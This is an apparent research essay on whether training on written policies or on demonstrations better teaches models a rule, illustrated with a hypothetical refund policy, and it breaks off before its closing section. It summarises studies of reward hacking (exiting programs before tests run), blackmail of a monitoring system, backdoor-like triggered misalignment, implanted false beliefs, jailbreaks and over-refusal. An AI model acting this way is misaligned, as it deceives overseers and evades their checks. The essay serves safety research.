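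The effects may have faded, or they may never have reached the agent tests. A document about an AI choosing to report a security flaw may teach a model to pick the right option on a questionnaire, but not what to do over dozens of steps with real tools. If so, there was no effect on the agent tests for reasoning training to erase. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, which also left less room for the documents to make a difference.

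| | Kutasov and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small Claude model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | The constitution and Claude's character | AIs making good or bad choices | A subset of the same documents |
| Later training | Chat training, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Chat and safety training, no reinforcement learning | Reasoning training, no safety training |
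| Tests | Honeypots, constitution questions, simulated conversations | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions, chat, agent tasks |
| Documents' lead afterwards | Remained | Remained | Remained on multiple-choice questions, mixed in chat, absent on average in agent tasks |

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The effect lasted in both experiments that used tests resembling the documents. The studies differ on tests far from the documents, where Anthropic found a lasting benefit and OpenAI mostly didn't. Anthropic's documents might carry over better because they explain the principles and character of the model being trained, while OpenAI's describe single decisions by various AIs. But Anthropic's later training, unlike OpenAI's, also rewarded good behaviour. Comparing the two sets of documents under the same later training would show which difference matters.

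### When later training teaches something bad

Models that learn one bad habit sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, training on careless medical advice can lead a model to praise dictatorship. Documents might prevent this spread by changing how the model interprets the habit, even if they can't prevent the habit itself.

Tice and colleagues found no such protection. They fine-tuned their models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on documents about good AIs. None was consistently more resistant than the others. A lead that had lasted through 728 million tokens of neutral data gave no dependable protection against harmful data, so testing durability under one kind of further training doesn't establish it under another.

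In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use documents to protect a model from the effects of reward hacking, which means getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, already trained as an assistant, on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find such flaws. Then they gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing those tests, which it could do by ending the program before any test ran.

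After this training, the models with documents were more misaligned than those without. The misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model uses blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague. Four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the probability that all four runs with documents would score higher than all five without them is 1 in 126, or 0.008, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five.

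The documents had already raised misalignment on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, so the arms didn't start equal. When Jose and Stastny left that test out, the starting gap was much smaller and the final difference remained (p = 0.016), so the starting gap is unlikely to explain the whole result. The models with documents also learned to cheat sooner, but both groups ended up cheating almost every time.

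Questions about reward hacking had not revealed the problem beforehand. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. A much simpler method, called inoculation prompting, worked better. When the training prompt included a line saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the model learned to cheat without its behaviour becoming worse in general.

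Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already connected reward hacking with bad behaviour, and 200 million tokens couldn't undo what it had learned in pretraining. To check that documents can influence later reinforcement learning, they wrote 19,000 new ones linking reward hackers with consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are good, a link the original model didn't make. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave significantly more consequentialist answers to moral questions, while learning to cheat without them had little effect. The explanation fits both results, but the two sets of documents differ in subject and size as well as in whether the link was new. If they are right, Larkfield's clause 3 would be easier to teach than a rule that goes against what most shops do.

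O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to the vocabulary of the 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Super and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to the documents, AIs may behave badly in a quarantine mode marked by the token, and they behave well everywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. The model gave harmful advice in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German, still appeared without the token.

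The documents also helped when reinforcement learning rewarded harmful advice. When the documents mixed three kinds of misbehaviour, every run stayed close to zero misconduct outside quarantine mode, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. But inoculation prompting did better than the documents when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, and it did at least as well in the fine-tuning experiments.

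The method is also fragile. It didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced misconduct in general but not harmful advice. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised harmful advice from 26 to 38 percent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learns the many examples of misconduct better than the condition attached to them, much as it might learn the forbidden act from a prohibition. Writing "quarantine mode" in the prompt without the special token brought harmful advice back up to 51 percent.

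O'Brien and colleagues gave a meaningless token a meaning, then put the token into the later training themselves. Jose and Stastny tried to change the meaning of something the model already knew, for later training whose prompts nobody would adjust. The first task fits their idea that new links are easier to teach, but it is less useful to a developer who doesn't control the later training. Neither study compares documents with demonstrations, and the quarantine documents consist largely of sample conversations with comments.

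Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) come nearer to that comparison in *(Mis)generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*. They tried to limit the wider damage from training a model to help with every request, using demonstrations that follow a constitution, with or without synthetic documents. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, adding the documents brought no improvement, and the models with documents showed more misconduct that appears only in certain contexts. In the reproduction of *Model Spec Midtraining*, by contrast, adding documents to demonstrations reduced misconduct at every share of opposing examples. The opposing replies there directly reversed the behaviour in the demonstrations, while helpful-only training does its wider damage indirectly. Documents may help against direct reversal but not against indirect damage. However, the experiments also used different documents and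 tests, and neither matched the behaviour of its two arms before training on the harmful data.

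## What recall tests, stated values and adversarial prompts measure

Researchers can reach different conclusions about whether training on a policy worked, depending on what they measure. In Dispatch, for example, conflicting demonstrations changed which crews the charter-trained model chose but hardly affected its score on a quiz about the charter.

The table lists seven outcome measures, with examples from Larkfield. The last column shows the arm whose training data most resemble the test. That arm has an advantage even if both arms learned the policy equally well.

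| Measure | What a high score shows | How a model could earn it without learning the policy | Arm favoured by the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the rule ("What does clause 3 say?") | The model has stored the wording | Completing a memorized sentence | Rule text |
| Stating a value ("Should gift-card money ever go to a bank card?") | The model supports the rule when asked | Repeating an opinion from its training text, or picking the answer that sounds responsible | Rule text |
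| Acting correctly on familiar cases (the kettle again) | The model has fitted its demonstrations | Remembering the reply | Demonstrations |
| Acting correctly on new cases (a toaster bought with a gift card) | The behaviour extends beyond the training cases | Using a shortcut, such as sending every refund to a gift card | Demonstrations |
| Citing the rule as a reason | The model connects the rule with this kind of case | Adding a stock phrase to a decision it would have made anyway | Reasoned demonstrations |
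| Resisting pressure (the customer asks three times) | The behaviour survives objections | Refusing everything, or repeating its first answer | Demonstrations with persistent customers, or rule text that argues for the rule |
| Not over-applying the rule (a Mastercard purchase refunded to the Mastercard) | The model keeps the rule within its limits | Never having learned the rule | Demonstrations that include such cases |

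Recall and stated values are easy to test and useful for diagnosis. If a model can't recite clause 3 in any form, training on the rule text probably failed to teach it the clause. A good recall score is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave, although Anthropic's models with better recall of the constitution blackmailed less.

Tests of action can mislead as well, as when the Python 4 models solved problems through workarounds instead of the held-out rules. The last two measures in the table are particularly easy to pass by accident, so researchers should report them together. Let h be the share of forbidden requests that a model turns down, and k the share of permitted requests that it grants. A balanced score is

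$$B = \frac{h + k}{2}$$

A model that refuses every request has h = 1 and k = 0, and one that grants every request has h = 0 and k = 1. Both score 0.5 overall, although each gets a perfect score on one of the two tests.

### How deep does document training go?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish recall from deeper learning, using false facts instead of policies. The study taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The claims ranged from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

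The study compared three methods. The first put the claim in the system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second, mechanistic editing, changed selected weights directly to replace one association with another. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents (about 20 million tokens) consistent with the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested three properties of what the model had learned:

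- **Generality.** The model did tasks that depend on the claim without any mention of it. For the cake claim, it wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
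- **Internal representation.** They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They then checked how the probes classified the implanted claims.

Prompting and training on documents both did well on generality, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the claim, but the document-trained models kept it and argued for it, except when it was among the most implausible. Extra reasoning made little difference. Given up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B switched sides in at most 10 percent of cases.

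The standard probes would have missed this difference, because they classified the claims as true after both prompting and document training. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter test. They taught 20 false and 20 true claims together to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to pick out the false claims among these 40 and 20 further facts. They tested each topic with a probe trained on the other 59. These adversarial probes detected most of the false claims, but missed document-trained ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

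Detection by the probes doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the synthetic documents, though. The documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up on this.

Several of their side experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. When they replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, keeping the dataset the same size, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. The two datasets would have scored about the same on a recall test. They also told an untrained model to pretend that the claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to examine its own reasoning, so direct questions can't distinguish learning from role-play.

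One model passed one test and failed another on the same claim. After training on documents about a false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Larkfield's clause 3 probably resembles the plausible claims, because a model's earlier training contains nothing that contradicts it. Plausibility also inflates scores. The untrained model already agreed with many of the false news events, so each score should be reported beside the untrained model's.

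The results apply less directly to conduct. Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated facts, not normative beliefs. A customer who wants an exception rarely denies that clause 3 exists, and a model can defend the clause in a debate and still make the exception. Stubbornness also has a drawback, because the trained models defended falsehoods against correct arguments. If Larkfield changes its policy, it will want a model that accepts the correction.

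The experiment had no demonstration arm either. The researchers tried chats in which the assistant asserts the claim, but these are rule text in chat form. The chats worked less well than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, as is usual, and equally well when the loss also covered the user's messages.

### Rules that turn up where they don't belong

Document training can make a model bring up the documents' subject too often. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In their example, a user asks what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and the answer mentions Relyvrio. A Larkfield model with this problem might talk about gift cards to a customer who asks about opening hours.

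Mixing in ordinary web text reduced the problem without weakening the belief much. So did beginning every document with a fixed tag and leaving the tag out of the loss, which taught the model to bring up the subject after the tag and less often elsewhere. Even then, the trained models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Demonstrations can cause a different kind of over-application, in which the model repeats an action. For example, Google DeepMind's model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" A fair test counts both unwanted mentions, which would mainly expose faults in a document arm, and unwanted actions, which would mainly expose faults in a demonstration arm.

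### Arguments and disguised requests

The term "adversarial prompt" covers several kinds of test that measure different abilities. In one kind, the customer argues against the rule, for example by saying that clause 3 is unfair or that Larkfield has abolished it. The rule clearly applies, so the test measures whether the model keeps to it despite the customer's argument.

In a disguised request, the customer hides the fact that the rule applies, for example by calling the Mastercard refund a goodwill payment or mentioning it among unrelated questions. The model first has to recognize that the rule applies. A third kind of prompt contains no trick and only resembles part of the training data in wording or format.

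The debates run by Slocum and colleagues belong to the first kind. The researchers also surrounded a question with up to ten distracting remarks, which is closer to disguise, and the document-trained models answered as before. Translating the questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean also made no difference, although all the documents were in English. But these changes obscured only the question, and the researchers were not trying to get the model to do something it had learned to refuse.

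Averaging scores across the three kinds of attack would hide what each arm had learned. Documents that explain the purpose of clause 3 give a model answers to a customer's arguments, while demonstrations with oddly worded requests give it practice in recognizing disguised requests. A test with only one kind of attack would favour one arm.

### Training on reasoning that cites the policy

Much of the evidence on disguised requests comes from safety training, in particular from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes it in four steps:

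1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, have the model reason about a request and answer it, then delete the policy from the prompt. Another model that can read the policy filters out poor results.
3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can read the policy.

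Deliberative alignment is a form of context distillation, but the reasoning it trains on refers to the policy and repeats parts of it. The trained tokens therefore contain both rule text and a demonstration of how to apply it. OpenAI argued that models trained only on labelled examples have to work out the standard behind them, which wastes data and leads to poor decisions in borderline cases. Deliberative alignment can't test that argument by itself, because it combines rule-text and demonstration training.

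OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two benchmarks. StrongREJECT tests models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. OpenAI reported that o1 was better at refusing the jailbreaks and refused fewer of the harmless requests, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the result. But these models differ in far more than their safety training, and o1 could reason before answering.

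The ablations are more informative about the method. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, they showed that supervising the reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined its safety reasoning. This separates the effects of the training stages, but not those of the policy's wording and the examples of applying it. An additional arm could separate these by training on the same answers, with equally long reasoning that never refers to the policy.

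*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It compared four versions of Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model: one with no safety training, one trained on plain refusals, one trained on reasoning about safety codes, and one trained on reasoning about simpler codes illustrated with cases. In the outputs the paper prints for one harmful request, all three safety-trained versions refused, but only the two trained on reasoning explained why, so the refusals alone would not distinguish the three.

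Measuring over-refusal can reveal a side effect of training. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trained models through self-distillation, a form of context distillation, and reduced the success rate of attacks on the Fortress benchmark by up to 45.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and up to 25.0 percent for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. On XSTest, the other training methods made models refuse harmless requests considerably more often, which *PolicyAlign* largely avoided. The paper credits its policy-based method, which it contrasts with fitting demonstrations. But in self-distillation the training signal also comes from the model itself, so training changes less of the model's other behaviour. That could explain the milder side effects even if the policy's wording contributed nothing.

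The choice of teacher model, which writes the training data, also matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models handled the training prompts more safely, and it attributes unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the student's base model. A comparison should therefore use the same teacher for every arm.

### A correct reason before a wrong action

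A model can cite the right rule in its reasoning and still take the wrong action. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognized harmful prompts and leaned towards refusal through most of their reasoning, but that this tendency dropped sharply just before the answer. There was a similar gap between reasoning and action in the dispatch model that used the charter to narrow down the crews and then picked the cheapest.

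Conversely, a model can act correctly and cite a rule that had no part in its decision. To check for this at Larkfield, an experimenter can change one fact and see whether the reason and the action change together. If the kettle customer had paid by Mastercard, clause 3 would require a refund to that card. A model that cites clause 3 but still issues the refund to a gift card has learned to cite the rule without learning to apply it.

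A second check is to edit the model's reasoning before it answers, replacing clause 3 with an invented clause that lets the customer choose the card. If the refund never changes, the cited reason probably has little influence on the action.

### Models that fail when the prompt looks familiar

A model can pass ordinary tests and still behave badly when the prompt resembles part of its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in the case of emergent misalignment. They trained models on harmful demonstrations and tried several known remedies, such as mixing in harmless data. Then they asked the usual test questions, both unchanged and altered to resemble the harmful data.

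In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

Other experiments used code with deliberate security flaws. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over eight questions unrelated to programming.

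| Model and training data | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling the harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

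For the mixtures, the only resemblance was an instruction to write the answer inside a code template. Testing GPT-4o with ordinary prompts would have revealed almost no difference between a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and one trained on 90 percent.

Some remedies were weaker than others. Training on harmless chats afterwards left about one bad answer in 240, which Dubiński and colleagues still count as another case of conditional misalignment. In the teaching experiment, GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3 percent). As a control, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code were given the same prompts and stayed near zero, which shows that the altered prompt didn't cause the bad answers by itself.

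A test prompt can resemble the training prompt in wording alone. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the original prompt, they nearly always did, and many also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A researcher choosing test prompts by meaning would probably not have tried that last prompt.

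Adding reasoning to the demonstrations seems to help somewhat. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, under a system prompt that asked for them, and tested it on other questions with the same prompt. Misaligned answers fell from 18.4 percent to 3.1 percent when the training data included another model's written reasoning. Using that model's answers with the reasoning deleted lowered the rate to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning text itself accounts for only the drop from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

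All these experiments taught bad behaviour through demonstrations, and none had an arm trained on rule text, but they suggest how a refund experiment could go wrong. Suppose 5 percent of Larkfield's sample chats came from an old web form, and staff using that form sent gift-card money to any card. The trained model might follow clause 3 in nearly every test but break it whenever a message has the layout of the old form. Good behaviour could also be conditional, so a model might follow clause 3 only in prompts that look like its demonstrations.

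### Testing each arm in both formats

Each arm therefore needs test prompts that resemble its own training data and prompts that resemble the other arm's. For the kettle, four prompts would cover recall and action in both formats:

| | Document format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A policy page that breaks off after "Larkfield refund policy, clause 3" | A user asks where gift-card refunds go |
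| Action | A staff memo about the kettle that breaks off before saying where the clerk sent the money | The customer asks for the $60 on the Mastercard |

The action prompts should use new cases, so that only the format is familiar. Suppose the rule-text arm gets 80 percent of the memos and 50 percent of the chats right, while the demonstration arm gets 55 percent of the memos and 90 percent of the chats right. Demonstrations would lead by 40 points on a chat-only test, but rule text would lead by 25 points on a memo-only test. Demonstrations lead by only 7.5 points on average across the two formats, so most of the difference in either test comes from the match between training and test format.

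The untrained model and the control arm should get the same prompts, in case one format is easier. In this example, Larkfield would still choose the demonstrations, because its customers write chats, not memos. But it should also test emails, web forms and any other way requests arrive, since a high score in chat doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in other formats.

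## A comparison designed from start to finish

The following comparison, which uses Larkfield's refund policy, is a proposal that nobody has run. It starts from an open model with about 12 billion parameters that already works as an assistant. Every run shuffles documents and chats together, so that neither benefits from coming last. Every model also gets the same short training on the answer format.

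### Five arms at one budget

Suppose a policy document averages 600 tokens, all of them trained. A demonstration averages 300 tokens, including 50 in the reply, and a reasoned demonstration averages 375, including 125 in the reply. The table shows what each arm contains at the main budget, first with the arms matched on total tokens and then with them matched on trained tokens.

| Arm | At 12 million total tokens | Trained tokens | At 1.2 million trained tokens | Total tokens |
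|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | 20,000 documents | 12 million | 2,000 documents | 1.2 million |
| Demonstrations | 40,000 | 2 million | 24,000 | 7.2 million |
| Reasoned demonstrations | 32,000 | 4 million | 9,600 | 3.6 million |
| Mixture | 10,000 documents, 20,000 demonstrations | 7 million | 1,000 documents, 12,000 demonstrations | 4.2 million |
| Unrelated text (another shop's delivery slots) | 10,000 documents, 20,000 chats | 7 million | 1,000 documents, 12,000 chats | 4.2 million |

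Larkfield would repeat both versions at a quarter and at four times this size, because the effect of documents can depend heavily on how many there are. In Dispatch, 50 million tokens of charter documents greatly changed Gemma 3 12B's choices. But when Baines and colleagues used only 1 million, the model followed the charter in 18 percent of conflict cases, compared with 21 percent for its control.

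The reasoned demonstrations need a companion arm in which a neutral remark of equal length replaces the explanation. Otherwise, Larkfield might credit the reasons with an effect that any extra sentence would have had. De la Fuente and Conmy found that such a remark can have a large effect in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other things, such as gifts. It boxed 10.3 percent of those answers. When every training reply also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 percent. When the added sentence didn't mention boxes, the rate was still 62.5 percent, and they have no explanation for this.

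One model should write the training text for every arm. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 and the student model each rewrite the same replies. Training on GPT-4.1's versions taught the intended trait more strongly but also lowered the student's score more on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. With a larger model, mixing in general instructions that the student had answered itself prevented most of this kind of damage. Adding these answers after the main training instead restored the score but eroded the trained behaviour. Every Larkfield arm would therefore include the same general chats from the beginning, answered by the starting model.

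### Adding rule text or replacing demonstrations

Comparing the mixture with the demonstrations arm measures replacement, because at a fixed budget the rule text takes the place of 20,000 demonstrations. To measure what rule text adds, both arms have to keep the same 20,000 demonstrations, and one of them needs filler where the other has rule text. A two-by-two design does this for both kinds of data:

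| | Delivery chats | Refund demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| **Delivery documents** | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
| **Refund rule text** | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

Each cell contains 10,000 documents and 20,000 chats, so all four match on both total tokens and trained tokens. Y₁₁ is the mixture arm and Y₀₀ is the unrelated-text arm, which leaves two new arms to train.

If each Y is an average score, adding rule text to the demonstrations gains Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, and adding it without them gains Y₁₀ − Y₀₀. As in the cream-cheese experiment, the interaction is the difference between these gains:

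$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

Adding rule text to demonstrations can raise a model's score even when replacing some of the demonstrations with rule text lowers it. Suppose a model trained on the mixture scores 50 percent, one trained on 20,000 demonstrations with filler scores 35, and one trained on 40,000 demonstrations scores 55. Adding the rule text gains 15 points, while replacing half of the demonstrations with it loses 5. With these results, a team should produce more demonstrations if it can, and otherwise add the rule text.

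The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. If Y₀₀ is 50 percent, Y₁₀ and Y₀₁ are both 80, and Y₁₁ is 94, the interaction is −16 points but almost zero in log-odds. Larkfield should choose the scale in advance, and percentage points are a good choice because they convert directly into numbers of refunds.

### Five clauses demonstrated, three held out

The rule text covers all eight clauses, but the demonstrations depend on only five of them. The three held-out clauses change from run to run, in case some are easier than others:

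| Split | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out clauses | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 6 | 4, 6, 7 | 5, 7, 8 | 1, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 7 | 2, 3, 8 |

Each clause is missing from the demonstrations in three splits, and no two clauses are missing together in more than one split. Clause 5 exempts faulty items from clauses 1, 2 and 4, so its demonstrations must avoid whichever of those clauses the split holds out. In split G, for example, they have to use faulty clearance items, because a refund for a faulty lamp after 60 days would bring in the 30-day limit, which that split holds out. No split holds out clauses 1, 2 and 4 together, because clause 5 would then have nothing to override.

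### The main measure and the other tests

The main measure is the share of test pairs on held-out clauses that a model passes. A pair is two chats that differ in one deciding fact, and the model has to get both right to pass. Each run gets 60 new pairs for each of its held-out clauses. The main comparison is Y₁₁ against Y₀₁ at the main budget. Larkfield would write all of this down before training.

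Every model also takes four other tests:

- **New cases** under the demonstrated clauses, in the same paired form.
- **Conflict cases**, in which the rival policy is to do whatever the customer asks.
- **Adversarial prompts**, with separate scores for customers who argue against a clause over three turns and customers who disguise their request.
- **Later training** on 5,000 more chats. Most are delivery bookings, but 0, 5, 20, 80 or 320 of them contradict the policy.

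The doses of contradicting chats start low because 164 examples out of 8,192 removed most of the documents' effect on charter-trained models in Dispatch. To compare how long the behaviour lasts, Larkfield would start from saved versions of each arm that have equal scores.

The zero dose is informative too. De la Fuente and Conmy took two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had published and trained them further on harmless general instructions. The model that had learned its policy from demonstrations alone lost up to 88 percent of its improvement on tests of misconduct, compared with up to 39 percent for the model that had trained on documents before demonstrations. Each model had only one run, but the gap is large enough to suggest that neutral training can separate the arms.

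### How many cases and how many runs

Suppose the model trained on demonstrations and filler passes 35 percent of the held-out pairs, and adding rule text raises this to 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.65\right]}{(0.50 - 0.35)^2} \approx 167$$

independent cases, where a pair counts as one case. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind.

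The comparison needs fewer cases when both arms answer the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models on each question, which removes noise from some questions being harder than others. If the two arms' results correlate at 0.3, about 117 cases are enough.

But 60 pairs about clause 7 aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that never learned the clause will fail nearly all of them. If results under the same clause have a correlation of ρ, then m cases from each of J clauses are worth only

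$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Jm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With three clauses, 60 cases each and ρ = 0.1, the 180 cases are worth 26. Adding more cases can never bring this above J/ρ, which is 30. Rotating the split raises the limit to 80 by bringing in all eight clauses.

Miller gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for such clusters. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a statistical model that gives each cluster its own random shift up or down. If Larkfield cares only about its own eight clauses, it can average over them and skip the correction for clusters. It does need the correction to make a claim about rules in general, though with only eight clauses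 even the corrected errors are rough.

Results also cluster by training run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 36-billion-weight model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some of the starting weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range was larger than every effect of data and training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had written down. With only three runs, the standard deviation is very uncertain, and they put it between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

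Testing one model on more cases can't remove this variation. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, R the number of runs, n the number of fresh cases for each run and p the pass rate, the standard error of an arm's average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}}$$

If σ is 4.4 points and p is 50 percent, the standard error is 4.4 points for one run tested on 10,000 cases and 2.9 points for four runs tested on 167 cases each.

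An exact permutation test treats each run as one observation. It counts how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Jose and Stastny reported a p-value of 1/126, about 0.008, which is the smallest possible with five runs against four, however many questions each model answers. With three runs in each arm, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so a two-sided test can't reach the 5 percent level.

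At the main budget, Larkfield would train eight runs per arm, one for each split, and sixteen for each cell of the two-by-two design. The interaction combines four averages instead of two, so it needs twice as many runs per cell for the same precision. If runs differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 5 points both for a comparison of two arms with eight runs each and for the interaction with sixteen runs per cell. A true difference of 15 points would be three standard errors.

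Because every arm uses the same splits, Larkfield can subtract one arm's score from another's within each split and test the eight differences. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/2⁸, again about 0.008, which limits how many comparisons Larkfield can make. Holm's correction, which *evalci* offers for multiple comparisons, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons the threshold is about 0.007, so no result could pass.

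With four runs per arm at the smaller and larger budgets, the experiment requires 216 runs and about 2.7 billion tokens, not counting the shared general chats and the later training. This token total is less than three times that of the largest document run in Dispatch.

All these runs start from the same public model, so they can't show how much the results depend on that model. The dependence may be strong. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned 43 models, pretrained with different random seeds, ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent of the variation in how well the fine-tuned models generalized. Repeating the two-by-two design with a second starting model would be a modest check.

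### Checking the setting first

Baines and colleagues' advice on designing such experiments comes largely from their own mistakes. They did not first run a small trial on a ready-made assistant model, and they lost staff time and computing time as a result. Larkfield could start with one small run on each kind of data, then repeat one of the runs with new seeds to estimate σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also recommend measuring the variation between seeds before any other comparison.

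The next step is to check how the model behaves before training. If it already enforces clause 1 most of the time, it has little left to learn from the training. Changing the limit to an unusual one, such as 23 days, in the documents, demonstrations and tests would fix this. For conflict cases, Larkfield needs something it can adjust gradually, as Baines and colleagues adjusted prices. It could vary how strongly the customer insists until the untrained model sides with the shop about half the time.

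The two policies also have to be distinguishable. In the first version of Dispatch, the charter sometimes left several crews to choose from, and models picked the cheapest of them, so a single choice could satisfy both motives. Larkfield's clause 3 has a similar gap, because it allows a refund to the original payment method or to a saved gift card. A model that only tries to please customers will follow the clause whenever they ask for either one. The conflict cases should therefore only include requests that the clause forbids. Baines and colleagues suggest planning a set of very easy cases in advance to catch problems like this.

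### Damage that looks like a failure to learn

A model might also fail the refund tests because training damaged it in some general way. Arcadia Alignment's June 2026 research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes tests on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have unusual traits. Most still did well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they were worse at following instructions and at predicting ordinary web text, and their preferences were less consistent. One used its reasoning format correctly 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. Some had been trained on synthetic documents about an invented AI called PRISM-4, and 15.2 percent of their 18,584 replies mentioned it or its invented maker.

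Commenters considered this weak evidence of damage. One, who had helped build some of the models, explained that those models were trained without the reasoning format, which probably accounts for the 56 percent. Another wrote that predicting web text is a poor test of an assistant, and that some of the models weren't meant to follow instructions precisely.

The same tests are still useful for comparing Larkfield's arms, because the question there is whether one arm degraded more than another. Baines and colleagues ran them on their dispatch models and found MMLU scores largely unchanged, but somewhat more refusals of harmless requests, which could easily distort a refund test. Larkfield can also repeat the refund cases with all eight clauses in the prompt. If one arm still does worse than the others, forgetting the policy can't fully explain the gap.

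### Three possible results

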